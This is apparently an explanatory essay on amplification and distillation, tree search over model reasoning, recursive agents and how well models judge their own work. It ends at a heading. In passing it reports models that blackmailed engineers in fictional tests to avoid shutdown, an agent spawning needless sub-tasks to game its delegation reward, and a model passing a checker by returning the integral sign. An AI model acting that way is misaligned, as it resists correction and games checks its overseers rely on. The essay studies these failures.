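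Two details of Christiano's account are wrong. AlphaGo Zero used search from its first game, but he writes that supervised learning trains the network's two outputs and that the program searches "once we have these", as if the training came first. He also includes "a rollout to see who wins" in the search, but AlphaGo Zero's search used no rollouts. The analogy still holds after both corrections. The first strengthens it, because search during training gave the policy a target to learn from. The original AlphaGo did not use tree search while it was learning, so its policy had no such target.

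Christiano's main concern is keeping a system's aims intact. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. A powerful search for whatever scores highest on a simple goal would find outcomes that people never wanted. He suggests amplifying the policy by letting it think longer instead. If the policy starts out close enough to wanting what people want, more thinking might make it both smarter and better aligned with what they intend. This is a conjecture, and it depends heavily on the policy starting out close enough.

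People judge a Go program only by how often it wins, which can obscure the distinction between capability and alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, separates the two. A program that tries to win but plays badly is aligned but weak. A program with a strong tree search and a value function that rates positions arbitrarily will be very good at steering games toward positions it rates highly, whether or not those positions lead to a win.

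AlphaGo Zero starts out badly misjudging many positions. Mennen argues that its search phase improves both capability and alignment, since playing further exposes these misjudgments, while retraining the network loses some of both because the network copies the search results imperfectly. The program improves overall because the gains are larger than the losses. He concludes that IDA can tolerate some damage to alignment from distillation, provided that the next amplification step repairs it.

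It is unclear what would do the repairing. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that somebody eventually wins a game of Go, which keeps the network's estimates from departing from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general, and said this was part of the reason for the 2018 experiments. Another commenter asked whether IDA isn't grounded too, since a person answers the questions at the bottom of the tree without help. It is, and that was enough in the permutation task. But a simulated game of Go produces a real winner even when both sides play at random, whereas a tree of bad sub-answers produces a bad answer. If H combines correct facts in the wrong way, nothing at the top of the tree reveals the mistake.

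### Yudkowsky's objections

*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out objections by its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Christiano's replies in between. Yudkowsky illustrates the grounding point with an imaginary Go network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state the first would reach after 100 steps, then run for longer, and the process repeats. If the original network's judgement stops improving, the whole chain stops there, because it has no outside signal of who is winning. Christiano accepts that amplification can't beat letting a person think for as long as they like. He thinks this is good enough, because people would eventually reach adequate answers to the questions they face.

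Yudkowsky also doubts that a system made of many well-intentioned workers, each doing a small part, would keep their good intentions. He imagines helpers who each work for a single day, long enough to learn algebra, and who must together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them could understand the method, but they might still produce it, just as clerks passing slips of paper could run a computer program they know nothing about. In that case, their good character would have no influence on what the program does. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language.

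Christiano replied that a system goes wrong because of particular optimisation pressures inside it. His plan is to start with weak agents that have none of these pressures, combine them in ways that add none, and repeat. He said he isn't assuming that good parts make a good whole. He thought the disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and wanted to settle it with experiments.

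A later theorem partly supports each side. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove that every computable problem has a recursive split in which each piece needs exponentially less text in view than a model working in one unbroken sequence. However, their construction breaks the run of an abstract computer into questions about single steps and memory positions, which are about as close to Yudkowsky's slips of paper as one could get. The number of nested calls can also grow exponentially. IDA needs a split whose pieces a person can understand and judge, and the theorem does not provide one.

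Another objection, from Yudkowsky, concerns training an AI to copy a person. Testing that a program solves Rubik's Cubes is much easier than testing that it does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send out phone signals. Yudkowsky calls this the "X-and-only-X" problem. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid it, and he considers that idea valuable. But he argues that imitating a person perfectly takes more ability than outperforming them, so an AI that could do it would already be dangerous. For example, a program that plays Go exactly like a particular old master is harder to build than one that beats him. An imperfect imitation that fools human judges could also be doing anything that humans can't detect.

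Christiano agreed that perfect imitation isn't realistic and said he doesn't rely on it. He would have a smarter overseer, produced by amplification, inspect the weaker model's reasoning for unwanted side effects. He would also add methods for finding situations in which a model is likely to behave badly. He wrote that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. Much of the argument for IDA therefore depends on tools outside the basic loop.

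### Whether distillation can be both safe and competitive

A safe method is of limited use if reckless competitors get far ahead of the teams using it. Hubinger distinguishes two ways of falling behind. Training may require so many resources that a leading team would lose its lead, which could happen with IDA if models rarely passed their safety inspections. Or the finished system may be unable to do the work people want from it, which could happen with IDA if some problems need a sudden insight that can't be reached by answering a tree of smaller questions.

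One commenter on Christiano's post thought safe distillation was the hardest part of the proposal, because it can use only models that people have reason to trust. Unrestricted training can use any model that works, so the commenter thought it would probably win by a lot. The commenter gave a 5% chance that OpenAI would take at most twice as long to build a general AI with safe IDA as without restrictions, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. Christiano had been more hopeful in 2017, when he put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually produce harmless, state-of-the-art agents at perhaps as high as 50%. But he told Yudkowsky that even a tenfold slowdown in computation, as distinct from development, would be almost hopeless.

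These numbers are guesses. Some evidence now exists on a narrower question, whether training on good behaviour carries over to situations outside the training set. IDA depends on this, since X will get questions that H never answered. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addressed a problem that Anthropic had found in its own and other companies' models, which sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like the test improved scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas, which look quite different from the test, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

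Training on the reasons behind a response seems to matter a great deal. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a short news summary, training on good responses alone reduced blackmail from 22% to 15% of cases, while training on the same responses with the ethical reasoning written out reduced it to 3%. Fine-tuning on chosen responses is essentially the distillation step of IDA, though Kutasov and colleagues did not run IDA itself. The 2018 version of IDA trained X on answers alone. If the result holds more widely, developers should keep H's reasoning in the training data, which would also make X's methods easier to inspect.

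So good behaviour can transfer far beyond the training examples, but whether it does depends heavily on what those examples contain. IDA would need it to transfer in every round.

### Decomposition in language models

In 2021, OpenAI researchers trained a model to summarise whole books, an early use of decomposition with real text. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, until a single summary was left.

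*LADDER* (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025) uses "decomposition" to mean generating easier variants of a problem, rather than splitting it into parts whose answers are combined. The model takes an integral it can't solve, writes easier variants, then easier variants of those, and practises on all of them by reinforcement learning, with a numerical program checking each solution. With ten training problems and about 500 variants of each, a small Llama model's accuracy on undergraduate integrals rose from 1% to 82%. When it trained on the ten problems without variants, its accuracy never exceeded 3% and then collapsed to zero, as one would expect if a model can't learn by selection from problems it always fails.

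A larger model's score rose from 50% to 73% on the 2025 qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It reached 90% after further practice on variants of the exam questions it had missed. The 90% is a lenient score, because a question counted as solved if the checker accepted any of the model's answers during that practice.

The model's "simpler" variants were sometimes harder than the original. One published example starts with the integral of (x² + 1)/(x⁴ + 2x² + 1) and gives x²/(x⁴ + 1) as a simpler variant. The original simplifies to 1/(x² + 1), a standard textbook integral, and the variant is considerably harder. The checker also had gaps. Early on, the model passed it by returning the integral sign itself, so Simonds and Yoshiyama had to add filters.

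Systems closer to Christiano's tree do combine sub-answers. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long text outside the model and lets the model write code that calls further copies of itself on pieces of the text. One test requires comparing almost every pair of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100, and with three levels of calls it scored 76. With the stored text and code but no sub-calls, it scored 43.9, so more than half of the gain came without delegation. On questions about computer code, GPT-5 scored 58 both with three levels of calls and with no sub-calls.

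Models use delegation much better after training. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained one model to play every role in the tree. Each copy earns a reward for its own task and, in some runs, a bonus for good delegation:

reward = own success + λ × (share of its sub-tasks that succeeded)

When the reward was the number of successful sub-tasks rather than the share, the model learned to launch many copies of itself on easy, unnecessary jobs, and its success on the real tasks fell sharply.

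One experiment tested a model with four billion parameters on a crafting game in which making one item requires making others first. After training only on tasks of medium difficulty, the recursive model solved 88% of the hard ones, against 20% for a model trained to work alone. On research questions that require several web searches in a row, it solved 40% against 24%, though the test had only 50 questions. The recursive model was 18 times slower on the questions that both could solve.

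Here a program can check the answer to the root task, but it often can't check the sub-tasks, and Gandhi and colleagues had another language model judge them. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) had the model judge its own sub-tasks. Before handing over a sub-task, the model writes weighted criteria for success, which it can't change after seeing the result. On a text game with several interdependent jobs, this system solved 65.1% of tasks, compared with 51.9% for Gandhi and colleagues' method. Letting the trained model try each sub-task twice and keep the attempt it rated higher added 2.4 points, less than the variation between runs of the single-attempt version.

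The self-written criteria helped little until Lyu and colleagues trained the model to write them, using sub-tasks whose outcomes an outside program or judge had labelled. With untrained criteria, the text-game score was 51.1%, no better than with the older method. On the crafting game, success fell from 74.8% to 65.8% when they added a reward for criteria that spread the scores out, which needs no labels. These results are a small example of the grounding objection, since the model could judge its own sub-answers usefully only after learning from outside judgements.

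These recursive systems also still build the tree for every answer. None of the three teams trained a model to give the tree's final answer in a single call, so they have tested amplification on language far more thoroughly than distillation, which IDA pairs with it.

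## Tree search over written reasoning

Teams that search over written reasoning have tested distillation as well as amplification. They run MCTS on mathematics problems, fine-tune the model on the best solutions the search finds, and in some cases repeat the process. School and competition problems suit this method because a solution can be judged by whether it reaches the known answer, as play in Go is judged by who wins.

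### How a search moves through text

The rules of Go define a move, but the designer of a tree search over text has to decide how much writing counts as one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the options in *When LLM Meets Tree Search*. In some systems, a node is the whole chain of steps so far, and the evaluator judges that chain. In others, a node is a single step, which is simpler to judge but leaves out the context. In a few, a node is a complete draft and moving along a branch means rewriting it, so the goal is to find the best draft rather than the best next step.

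The smallest step is one token. In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2023) tried one-token steps, with up to 50 options per token and trees 64 tokens deep. For mathematics, each step in their system, TS-LLM, was a sentence, with at most six options per step and eight steps per path. Even that small tree can have up to 6⁸ paths, or about 1.7 million.

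In *Toward Self-Improvement of LLMs via Imagination, Searching, and Criticizing*, Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024) let the length of each step vary. Their system, AlphaLLM, ended a step only at a line break that followed a formula, because the model tended to write many lines with little content. Compared with sentence-sized steps, this raised accuracy on the MATH problems from 44.1% to 45.4% and cut the average tree from 198 nodes to 148.

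Software samples a few continuations from the language model as candidate next steps and drops duplicates. AlphaLLM also merges steps with nearly the same wording, and it allows more branches where the choice of step seems to matter more. In *rStar-Math*, the model has to write Python code with every step, and the search deletes any step whose code fails to run.

A system can score a partial answer by finishing it with a rollout and checking the result, or by using an evaluator. Feng and colleagues compared two evaluators on Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24. With the same small model proposing steps, the system solved 64.8% of puzzles using a value function trained on the task, and 21.0% using GPT-3.5, a much stronger general model, prompted to evaluate the steps. AlphaLLM adds up three scores: a value function's estimate, a process reward model's rating of the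 latest step, and an outcome reward model's rating of quick rollouts by a smaller model.

The search then passes scores back up the path. A written solution has no opponent, so the scores do not change sign from level to level as they do in Go. Most mathematics systems average the scores. For code with reliable tests, Wei and colleagues recommend passing back the maximum, since one working program is enough.

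### One problem through the search

Consider the question "How many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5?" The answer is 47. The example uses the scoring from the first two rounds of rStar-Math, described by Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*. A solution with the right final answer scores +1 and any other scores −1. For each step s, Q(s) is the average result over its N(s) visits. The search chooses between steps with a rule called UCT:

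score(s) = Q(s) + c × √(ln(visits to the parent) / N(s))

Unlike PUCT, the rule in AlphaGo Zero, UCT ignores how likely the model thought each step was. It tries every proposed step once before repeating any. Suppose c is 3 and the model proposes two first steps:

- A: "There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5."
- B: "Seven of every 15 numbers qualify."

Both statements are true. The first six simulations might go like this:

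| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Path | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | untried | untried | A, then a rollout | 47 | +1 |
| 2 | 1.00 | untried | B, then a rollout | 42 | −1 |
| 3 | 3.50 | 1.50 | A, "Add them" | 53 | −1 |
| 4 | 2.22 | 2.14 | A, "Add them and subtract the 6 counted twice" | 47 | +1 |
| 5 | 2.37 | 2.53 | B, "100 × 7/15 is 46.7, so about 47" | 47 | +1 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.69 | B, "Six blocks of 15 give 6 × 7" | 42 | −1 |

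In the first simulation, the search selects A and the model writes the rest of the solution as a rollout. By the third simulation, A has a visit, so the search expands it. The model proposes two ways to continue, and the search follows one. The step it follows gives a final answer, so no rollout is needed. Backup adds each result to every step on the path. After four simulations, A has scored +1, −1 and +1, an average of 0.33, and its score in the fifth row is 0.33 + 3 × √(ln 4 / 3) ≈ 2.37. B has only one visit, so its exploration bonus is larger and the search returns to it.

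The tree now contains two complete solutions that end in 47. For each problem, rStar-Math keeps the two correct solutions whose steps have the highest average Q. The solution through A averages (0.33 + 1) / 2 = 0.67, and the one through B averages (−0.33 + 1) / 2 = 0.33. Both go into the training set because they are the only candidates, although the solution through B is right by luck. Its rounding gives 46 for the numbers up to 98, where the true count is 45. Its code would also run without an error. More simulations would probably produce a sounder solution to replace it, but the score depends only on final answers.

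Distillation here is cruder than in AlphaGo Zero. All of these systems fine-tune on the chosen text with the ordinary language-model loss, so the policy never sees the visit counts or learns how close the alternatives were. rStar-Math does use the rejected steps to train its evaluator, which Guan and colleagues call a process preference model. They pair steps that follow the same text, one that led to a right answer and one that led to a wrong one. In the example, "subtract the 6 counted twice" beats "Add them". If the evaluator gives the two steps scores r₁ and r₂, the loss for the pair is

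−log(1 / (1 + e^{−(r₁ − r₂)}))

The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.22 when they are 0.8 and −0.6. The evaluator learns only which step is better, because Q is too noisy, even after many rollouts, to show by how much. Training it to predict Q directly made the searches slightly worse, scoring 88.2% on MATH instead of 89.4%. From the third round on, the evaluator's score gives each new step a starting value before any rollout reaches it.

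### What the systems gained

The headline results combine the effects of retraining and of search at answer time. Retraining improves every later answer without extra computation per question, while search has to run again each time. The table separates the two effects. GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems, and the MATH problems come from competitions. Arrows show the change from before retraining to after it.

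| System and test | Base model | Evaluator | Rounds | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TS-LLM, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B | Value function and outcome model | 1 | 41.4% → 47.9% | 51.9% → 56.5% |
| AlphaLLM, GSM8K | Llama-2-70b | Three trained critics | 2 | 57.8% → 73.7% | 88.9% → 92.0% |
| AlphaLLM, MATH | WizardMath-70B | Three critics, one with algebra software | 1 | 20.7% → 23.6% | 48.7% → 51.0% |
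| rStar-Math, MATH | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Preference model | 4 | 58.8% → 78.4% | 75.2% (after round 1) → 89.4% |

Tian and colleagues report that AlphaLLM raised a model's GSM8K score from 57.8% to 92.0%. Search alone raised the score by 31.1 points, and retraining added only 3.1 more. Without search, retraining raised the score by 15.9 points to 73.7%, beating the 69.3% scored by the same base model fine-tuned on human-written solutions. For AlphaLLM, people supplied only final answers, which were used to train the critics. The roughly 14,300 new questions used for retraining had no answer key, so the critics chose which solutions to train on.

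Tree search may contribute little to the gain in TS-LLM. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by rejection sampling with 100 samples per question, and it scored 47.5%, almost the same as the 47.9% from tree search. Retraining the evaluators helped as well. With search on, the model scored 54.1% when only the policy was retrained, 53.2% when only the evaluators were, and 56.5% when both were.

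A third system, *ReST-MCTS* (2024), trained its own process reward model and ran the loop on three language models. The average score over three tests rose from 27.55% after the first round to 29.02% after the second on one model, and from 24.81% to 26.50% on another. Although the latter model's average rose, its MATH score fell from 31.06% to 24.40%, while its score on CEval-Hard, a set of difficult Chinese exam questions, rose from 17.11% to 26.32%.

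rStar-Math ran for longer and used far more problems, about 747,000 with known answers. Without search, its policy went from 58.8% on MATH to 69.6%, 73.6%, 75.8% and 78.4% over the four rounds. Guan and colleagues describe the method as working without distillation from superior models, which is hard to square with the first round. That round's solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters that scored 75.3% on MATH. More than half of the total gain therefore came from a larger teacher. The next three rounds used the small model's own searches and added 8.8 points, enough to overtake the teacher in round three.

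The share of Olympiad-level training problems with at least one correct solution rose from 21% in the first round to 81% in the last, partly because Guan and colleagues gave unsolved problems up to 128 extra rollouts. They then checked 20 of the problems that remained unsolved, found that the answer key was wrong for 19, and ran no further rounds.

They also tested whether tree search makes better training data than simple sampling. They fine-tuned the original model separately on solutions from different sources. Rejection sampling with 32 samples per problem gave 73.4% on MATH, and tree search gave 78.4%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, the scores were 13.3% and 26.7%. This is the best evidence from these systems that tree search can improve training, but some of the advantage may come from the many extra attempts the search made on the hardest problems.

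Another comparison shows how much the evaluator matters. Guan and colleagues kept the policy from round one and searched with each round's evaluator in turn, which raised accuracy on MATH from 75.2% to 87.0%. Replacing that policy with the much stronger one from round four added only 2.4 points.

### Why text is harder to search than Go

Jang's main doubt about using PUCT for language, which he explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that a model will hardly ever write the same step twice. If a model has a 90% chance of choosing each token in a 30-token step, it repeats the step word for word in about 4% of samples. At 70% per token, it does so in about one in 44,000.

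If each sampled continuation is visited only once, its Q is a single noisy result, and the visit counts only reproduce the model's own probabilities. Fine-tuning on those counts is like fine-tuning on unselected samples, which on average doesn't change the model.

TS-LLM avoids this by fixing a short list of options at each point, so visits can accumulate, but the search can never find a step that isn't on the list. On Game of 24, its AlphaZero-style search solved 41.6% of puzzles with six options per point, 63.3% with 20 and 74.5% with 50. Longer lists help, but they spread the search's visits over more branches. Jang also suspected that PUCT might be too greedy in text, favouring obvious thoughts that are correct but do not help solve the problem.

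A partial argument is also hard to evaluate. Jang said that value estimation is concrete in Go, but the value of a partial proof depends on which model finishes it, since a strong model can recover from a poor start. Suppose one step leads to the right answer 60% of the time and another 50%. It takes about 200 sampled completions of each to tell them apart, if the difference must be twice its standard error. By comparison, rStar-Math normally ran 16 rollouts for a whole problem.

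DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran into both difficulties. Its January 2025 paper on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 lists MCTS among its unsuccessful attempts. The team had the model mark its reasoning steps with tags, searched over them with a value model, trained both models on the results and repeated the process. There were far more possible continuations than in chess, so the team capped how many the search could explore from each node, but the model could then get stuck on solutions that were only locally good. They also struggled to train a value model fine-grained enough to guide each step. Search could still improve answers with an already trained value model, but repeating the training loop did not keep improving the model.

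### Sampling whole answers

The method that worked for R1 is simpler. For each question, the model writes a group of complete answers, and a program checks the final results. Each answer's weight in the training update is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and 4 of 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

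This avoids both problems with the tree. Nobody has to decide where a step ends or train a value function for unfinished arguments, and computers can generate all the answers at once. The model can also learn to search inside a single answer, by trying an approach and going back when it fails. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether this amounts to learning MCTS without explicit instruction. Jang agreed that models manage something like human reasoning without an explicit tree. The drawback is the credit assignment problem, since a useless detour in a right answer gets as much credit as the steps that mattered.

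A newer model writing single long answers has since outscored rStar-Math. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested the open model Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and no external search. It scored 94.4% on a 500-problem sample of MATH and 73.1% on AIME 2024. rStar-Math, with a policy of similar size, had reached 90.0% and 53.3% by searching over 64 solutions. The gap isn't a clean test of the two methods because Qwen3-8B is a newer model with different training throughout, but it does show that the scores of the 2023 and 2024 systems are out of date.

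### Where tree search pays

Search is most useful when the final result is easy to check and one early mistake can ruin everything after it. Wei and colleagues report typical gains of 10 to 40% in mathematics and programming. They find that search usually adds little to open-ended writing, which has no reliable check. They also warn against search when the question is easy, when checking uses most of the budget, or when the evaluator's scores correlate only weakly with correctness. In that last case, more search can make answers worse.

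Their 10 to 40% improvement is relative to greedy decoding, in which the model writes one answer and always takes the most likely token. This is a weak baseline because the search uses much more computation. Feng and colleagues made a fairer comparison with plain sampling, which generated a similar number of tokens and used the same outcome model to choose among its answers.

| Task | Plain sampling | Tokens | AlphaZero-style search | Tokens |
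|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 52.3% | 500 | 51.9% | 561 |
| Game of 24 | 50.6% | 684 | 63.3% | 412 |
| Logical deductions (PrOntoQA) | 83.2% | 273 | 99.4% | 190 |
| Chess endgames (win rate) | 73.8% | 782 | 96.9% | 797 |

The tree gave no advantage on word problems but did much better on the other three tasks, where the possible moves are more constrained and a bad one often ruins the attempt. This fits Jang's view that mathematics has more of the structure a search needs than, for example, a business negotiation. He considered it an open question whether forward search would return for language models, perhaps in a different form.

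Counting tokens still leaves out the evaluators. Wei and colleagues propose that researchers estimate the cost of each answer as

2 × P_policy × T_policy + 2 × P_eval × T_eval + cost of outside checks,

where P is a model's number of parameters and T is the number of tokens it processes. In AlphaLLM on GSM8K, the policy has 70 billion parameters, and the three critics have 13, 70 and 70 billion. If every token passed once through each of them, the policy would need 140 billion operations per token and the critics 306 billion. A count of the policy's tokens would miss more than two thirds of the computation, even before the quick rollouts.

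That makes it difficult to say whether tree search or reinforcement learning uses a fixed budget better. Feng and colleagues made one comparison, on a task where a reward model scores how helpful a reply is. One round of training on the results of tree search raised the model's reward from 0.39 to 1.87 when it replied without searching. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 2.53, but it had many rounds of updates. The retrained TS-LLM scored 2.67 when it also searched for each reply.

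A rougher comparison is with Alibaba's own version of rStar-Math's base model, which Alibaba developed and then trained with supervised training and reinforcement learning. Without search, Alibaba's version scored higher than rStar-Math's final policy on MATH (82.6% against 78.4%) but lower on the harder problems of Olympiad Bench (41.6% against 47.1%). Neither comparison holds computation equal, and they don't give either method a clear lead.

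### A chess model that explains its moves

Two 2026 studies return to board games, where search is reliable, and try to express the results of search in language. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained QUEEN, a model with about four billion parameters, to recommend a move and explain it in prose. They connected a small language model to Leela, a chess network that plays at a nearly superhuman level but produces no text. They first taught the language model to read piece positions and legal moves from Leela's internal signals, then fine-tuned it on explanations that GPT-5.6-Sol wrote for up to 15,000 positions.

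The loop then ran seven times. In each round:

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves. The chess engine Stockfish replaces the worst of them if all three are mistakes.
2. The model explains the three positions that follow. If its recommended reply in one of them is a mistake, the process moves to that position and starts again from there.
3. A second language model combines the three explanations into one account of why the best move is best.
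4. Stockfish compares the predicted line of play with the model's original one at the first move where they differ. If the new move is worse or illegal, the explanation is discarded by the software.
5. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

Its rating went from 1782 to 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697, close to a median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. GPT-5.6-Sol, which had supplied the first explanations, scored 2071. Each rating comes from only 32 games, so chance could easily move it by 60 points, and the dip in the fifth round may be noise.

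The result shows that a language model can learn to include analysis a few moves deep in its first answer, and can keep improving this way for more rounds than any of the mathematics systems managed. But much of the knowledge came from outside the model. Without Leela, it lost all 32 of its games at the first stage, and Stockfish both corrected moves and filtered the training data. The large language model that wrote the first explanations was less important. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced its text with template sentences built from Stockfish's older evaluation rules, the chess model started at 2115 and reached 2497 after three rounds, ahead of the main version at the same stage.

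QUEEN's explanations improved less than its play. GPT-5.6-Sol, acting as judge, gave QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 for its use of chess concepts such as forks and pins, and gave its own explanations 3.61. A judge may favour its own style, but Gemini-3.1-Pro also scored higher than QUEEN, at 3.30. Stockfish can reject a bad move but cannot check whether a written description of the move is true, and Bhaskar and colleagues think that false descriptions can pass from one round's explanations into the next.

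### Game searches as reading matter

Molfetta and colleagues kept the language model out of the search. They trained separate game-playing networks by self-play on four small games, including Connect 4 and a simplified Othello. For each position, a trained network ran 50 search simulations. Software turned the result into text that states the chosen move, an alternative, a likely reply and what follows from each. It then replayed every line of play in the game program and discarded records that did not match. The final set had about 15,600 examples, a fifth of them simple questions about the board.

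They tried two ways of training on this text. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the written analysis. In on-policy self-distillation, the model writes its own answer, and a frozen copy of it, which is also given the expert's analysis, computes probabilities for each next token. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, so the model gets guidance on text it would actually write.

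The second method worked better on Qwen3-4B-Base. The model's win rate on unfamiliar games rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%, although the training text contained only games. With ordinary fine-tuning, the mathematics average reached 30.3%. Adding rule variants of the games raised the average further, to 39.2%.

Most of that gain did not depend on search. As a control, Molfetta and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the expert's analysis with short explanations from a rule-based bot. The mathematics average still reached 33.9%, so the searches account for at most 2.7 of the 12.5 points. The rest may come from practice at following rules and finishing an answer in the required format, which a base model has had little of.

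The gains were also smaller for models with more training. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B went from 48.3% to 51.4% in mathematics, and the rule-following bot gave 51.0%. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B went from 74.9% to 75.0%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 19.5% to 19.2%.

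## How well a model can judge its own work

Stockfish could reject QUEEN's bad moves but could not check QUEEN's prose, and for most questions people ask a language model, no program exists to check the answers. The easiest substitute is the model itself. A developer can ask the model whether its own answers are right and train it on the ones it accepts, but this helps only if the model is better at judging answers than at producing them.

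Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this condition into a quantity. The generation-verification gap is the average quality of a model's outputs after its own judgements have filtered or reweighted them, minus their average quality before. Suppose that a share p of the answers is right, and that the model accepts a share a of the right answers and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

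gap = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b) − p.

If 30% of a model's answers are right (p), and the judge accepts 80% of the right answers (a) and 20% of the wrong ones (b), then about 63% of the accepted answers are right, a gap of 33 points over the full set. If a equals b, the gap is zero. A judge's accuracy can therefore be misleading. When 90% of a model's answers are right, a judge that accepts everything is also 90% accurate, but it is useless as a filter because it removes no wrong answers.

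### When checking is easier than producing

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of gap between judging an answer and producing one. A computational gap exists where a solution is hard to find but easy to test, as with a Sudoku grid. An aesthetic gap exists where a reader can recognise good prose without being able to write it. A factual gap exists where a model can recognise a fact but not recall it, because recognition needs only a yes or a no, while recall requires a whole sequence of correct tokens.

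To see how the factual gap arises, they fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to tell the true statements from false ones before they could produce the answers. In most cases the gap closed with more training. When the models were then trained on unrelated facts, their recall collapsed, while their recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher.

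A model can also fail to recognize that an answer is outdated. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text with a new one, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. Nothing in the new text indicated that the old answer was now wrong. Such a model would accept outdated answers if it judged its own training data.

Large commercial models show similar patterns. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time. By the formula, if it judged its own answers this accurately, 87% of those it accepted would be right. But the false scores in this test were altered versions of the true ones, and a model probably finds its own mistakes harder to reject.

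The gap was small or absent at both ends of the range. The models could recall and recognise recent stock index prices, which many web pages record, but could do neither for old lottery numbers. *Mind the Gap* also reports a gap near zero on trivia questions, where a model that lacks a fact has little to check its answer against. Longer reasoning made the GPT 5.4 models more likely to accept both true and false statements, and didn't close the factual gap.

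### An error that the judge never notices

A gap above zero means one round of filtering helps. Whether many rounds help depends on which errors the judge misses.

Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs are right, 65% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 5% are wrong in a way the evaluator never notices. The evaluator accepts 80% of the right outputs, 20% of the ordinary errors and all of the unnoticed ones. Each round retrains the model to match its accepted outputs. In the first round, the evaluator accepts 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24 + 0.13 + 0.05 = 0.42 of all outputs. Right outputs make up 0.24 / 0.42 = 57% of those accepted, so the new model is right 57% of the time.

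| Rounds of retraining | Right | Ordinary errors | Unnoticed errors | Outputs the evaluator accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 65% | 5% | 42% |
| 1 | 57% | 31% | 12% | 64% |
| 2 | 72% | 10% | 19% | 78% |
| 3 | 74% | 2% | 24% | 83% |
| 4 | 71% | 1% | 29% | 85% |

(The figures are rounded, so some rows don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Accuracy rises at first because the filter removes ordinary errors faster than the unnoticed ones spread. By the third round, few ordinary errors are left. From then on, the ratio of unnoticed errors to right answers grows by a factor of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 each round. The two are equally common after about eight rounds, and after 20 rounds the model is right only 6% of the time. The last column never falls, so a developer who watched only the evaluator's scores would see steady improvement.

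Long-run accuracy depends on which kind of output has the highest acceptance rate. If the evaluator accepted every right answer, unnoticed errors could no longer increase relative to them, and accuracy would level off at 0.30 / 0.35, or about 86%. Wrongly rejecting good answers therefore contributes as much to the decline as missing bad ones.

Suppose somebody repairs the evaluator after the third round, so that it accepts only 20% of the errors it used to miss. The next round brings accuracy to 92%. If the evaluator had been repaired from the start, accuracy would have risen from 30% to 63%, 87%, 96% and 99% over four rounds. But the model can't find the fault by itself, because it accepts these errors every time. Somebody has to check a sample of accepted outputs by other means. In a sample of 50 from the first round's training set, about six would contain the unnoticed error.

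The example assumes that every problem has the same mix of outputs, that retraining reproduces the accepted mix perfectly, and that the evaluator never changes. In a closed loop the evaluator is the model, so its judgements would change along with its answers, for better or worse. The example also assumes that the model can repeat the unnoticed error on new problems, as with the lucky rounding in the search for multiples of 3 and 5. A wrong answer to a single question may not spread to other problems.

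### Which of a judge's errors spread

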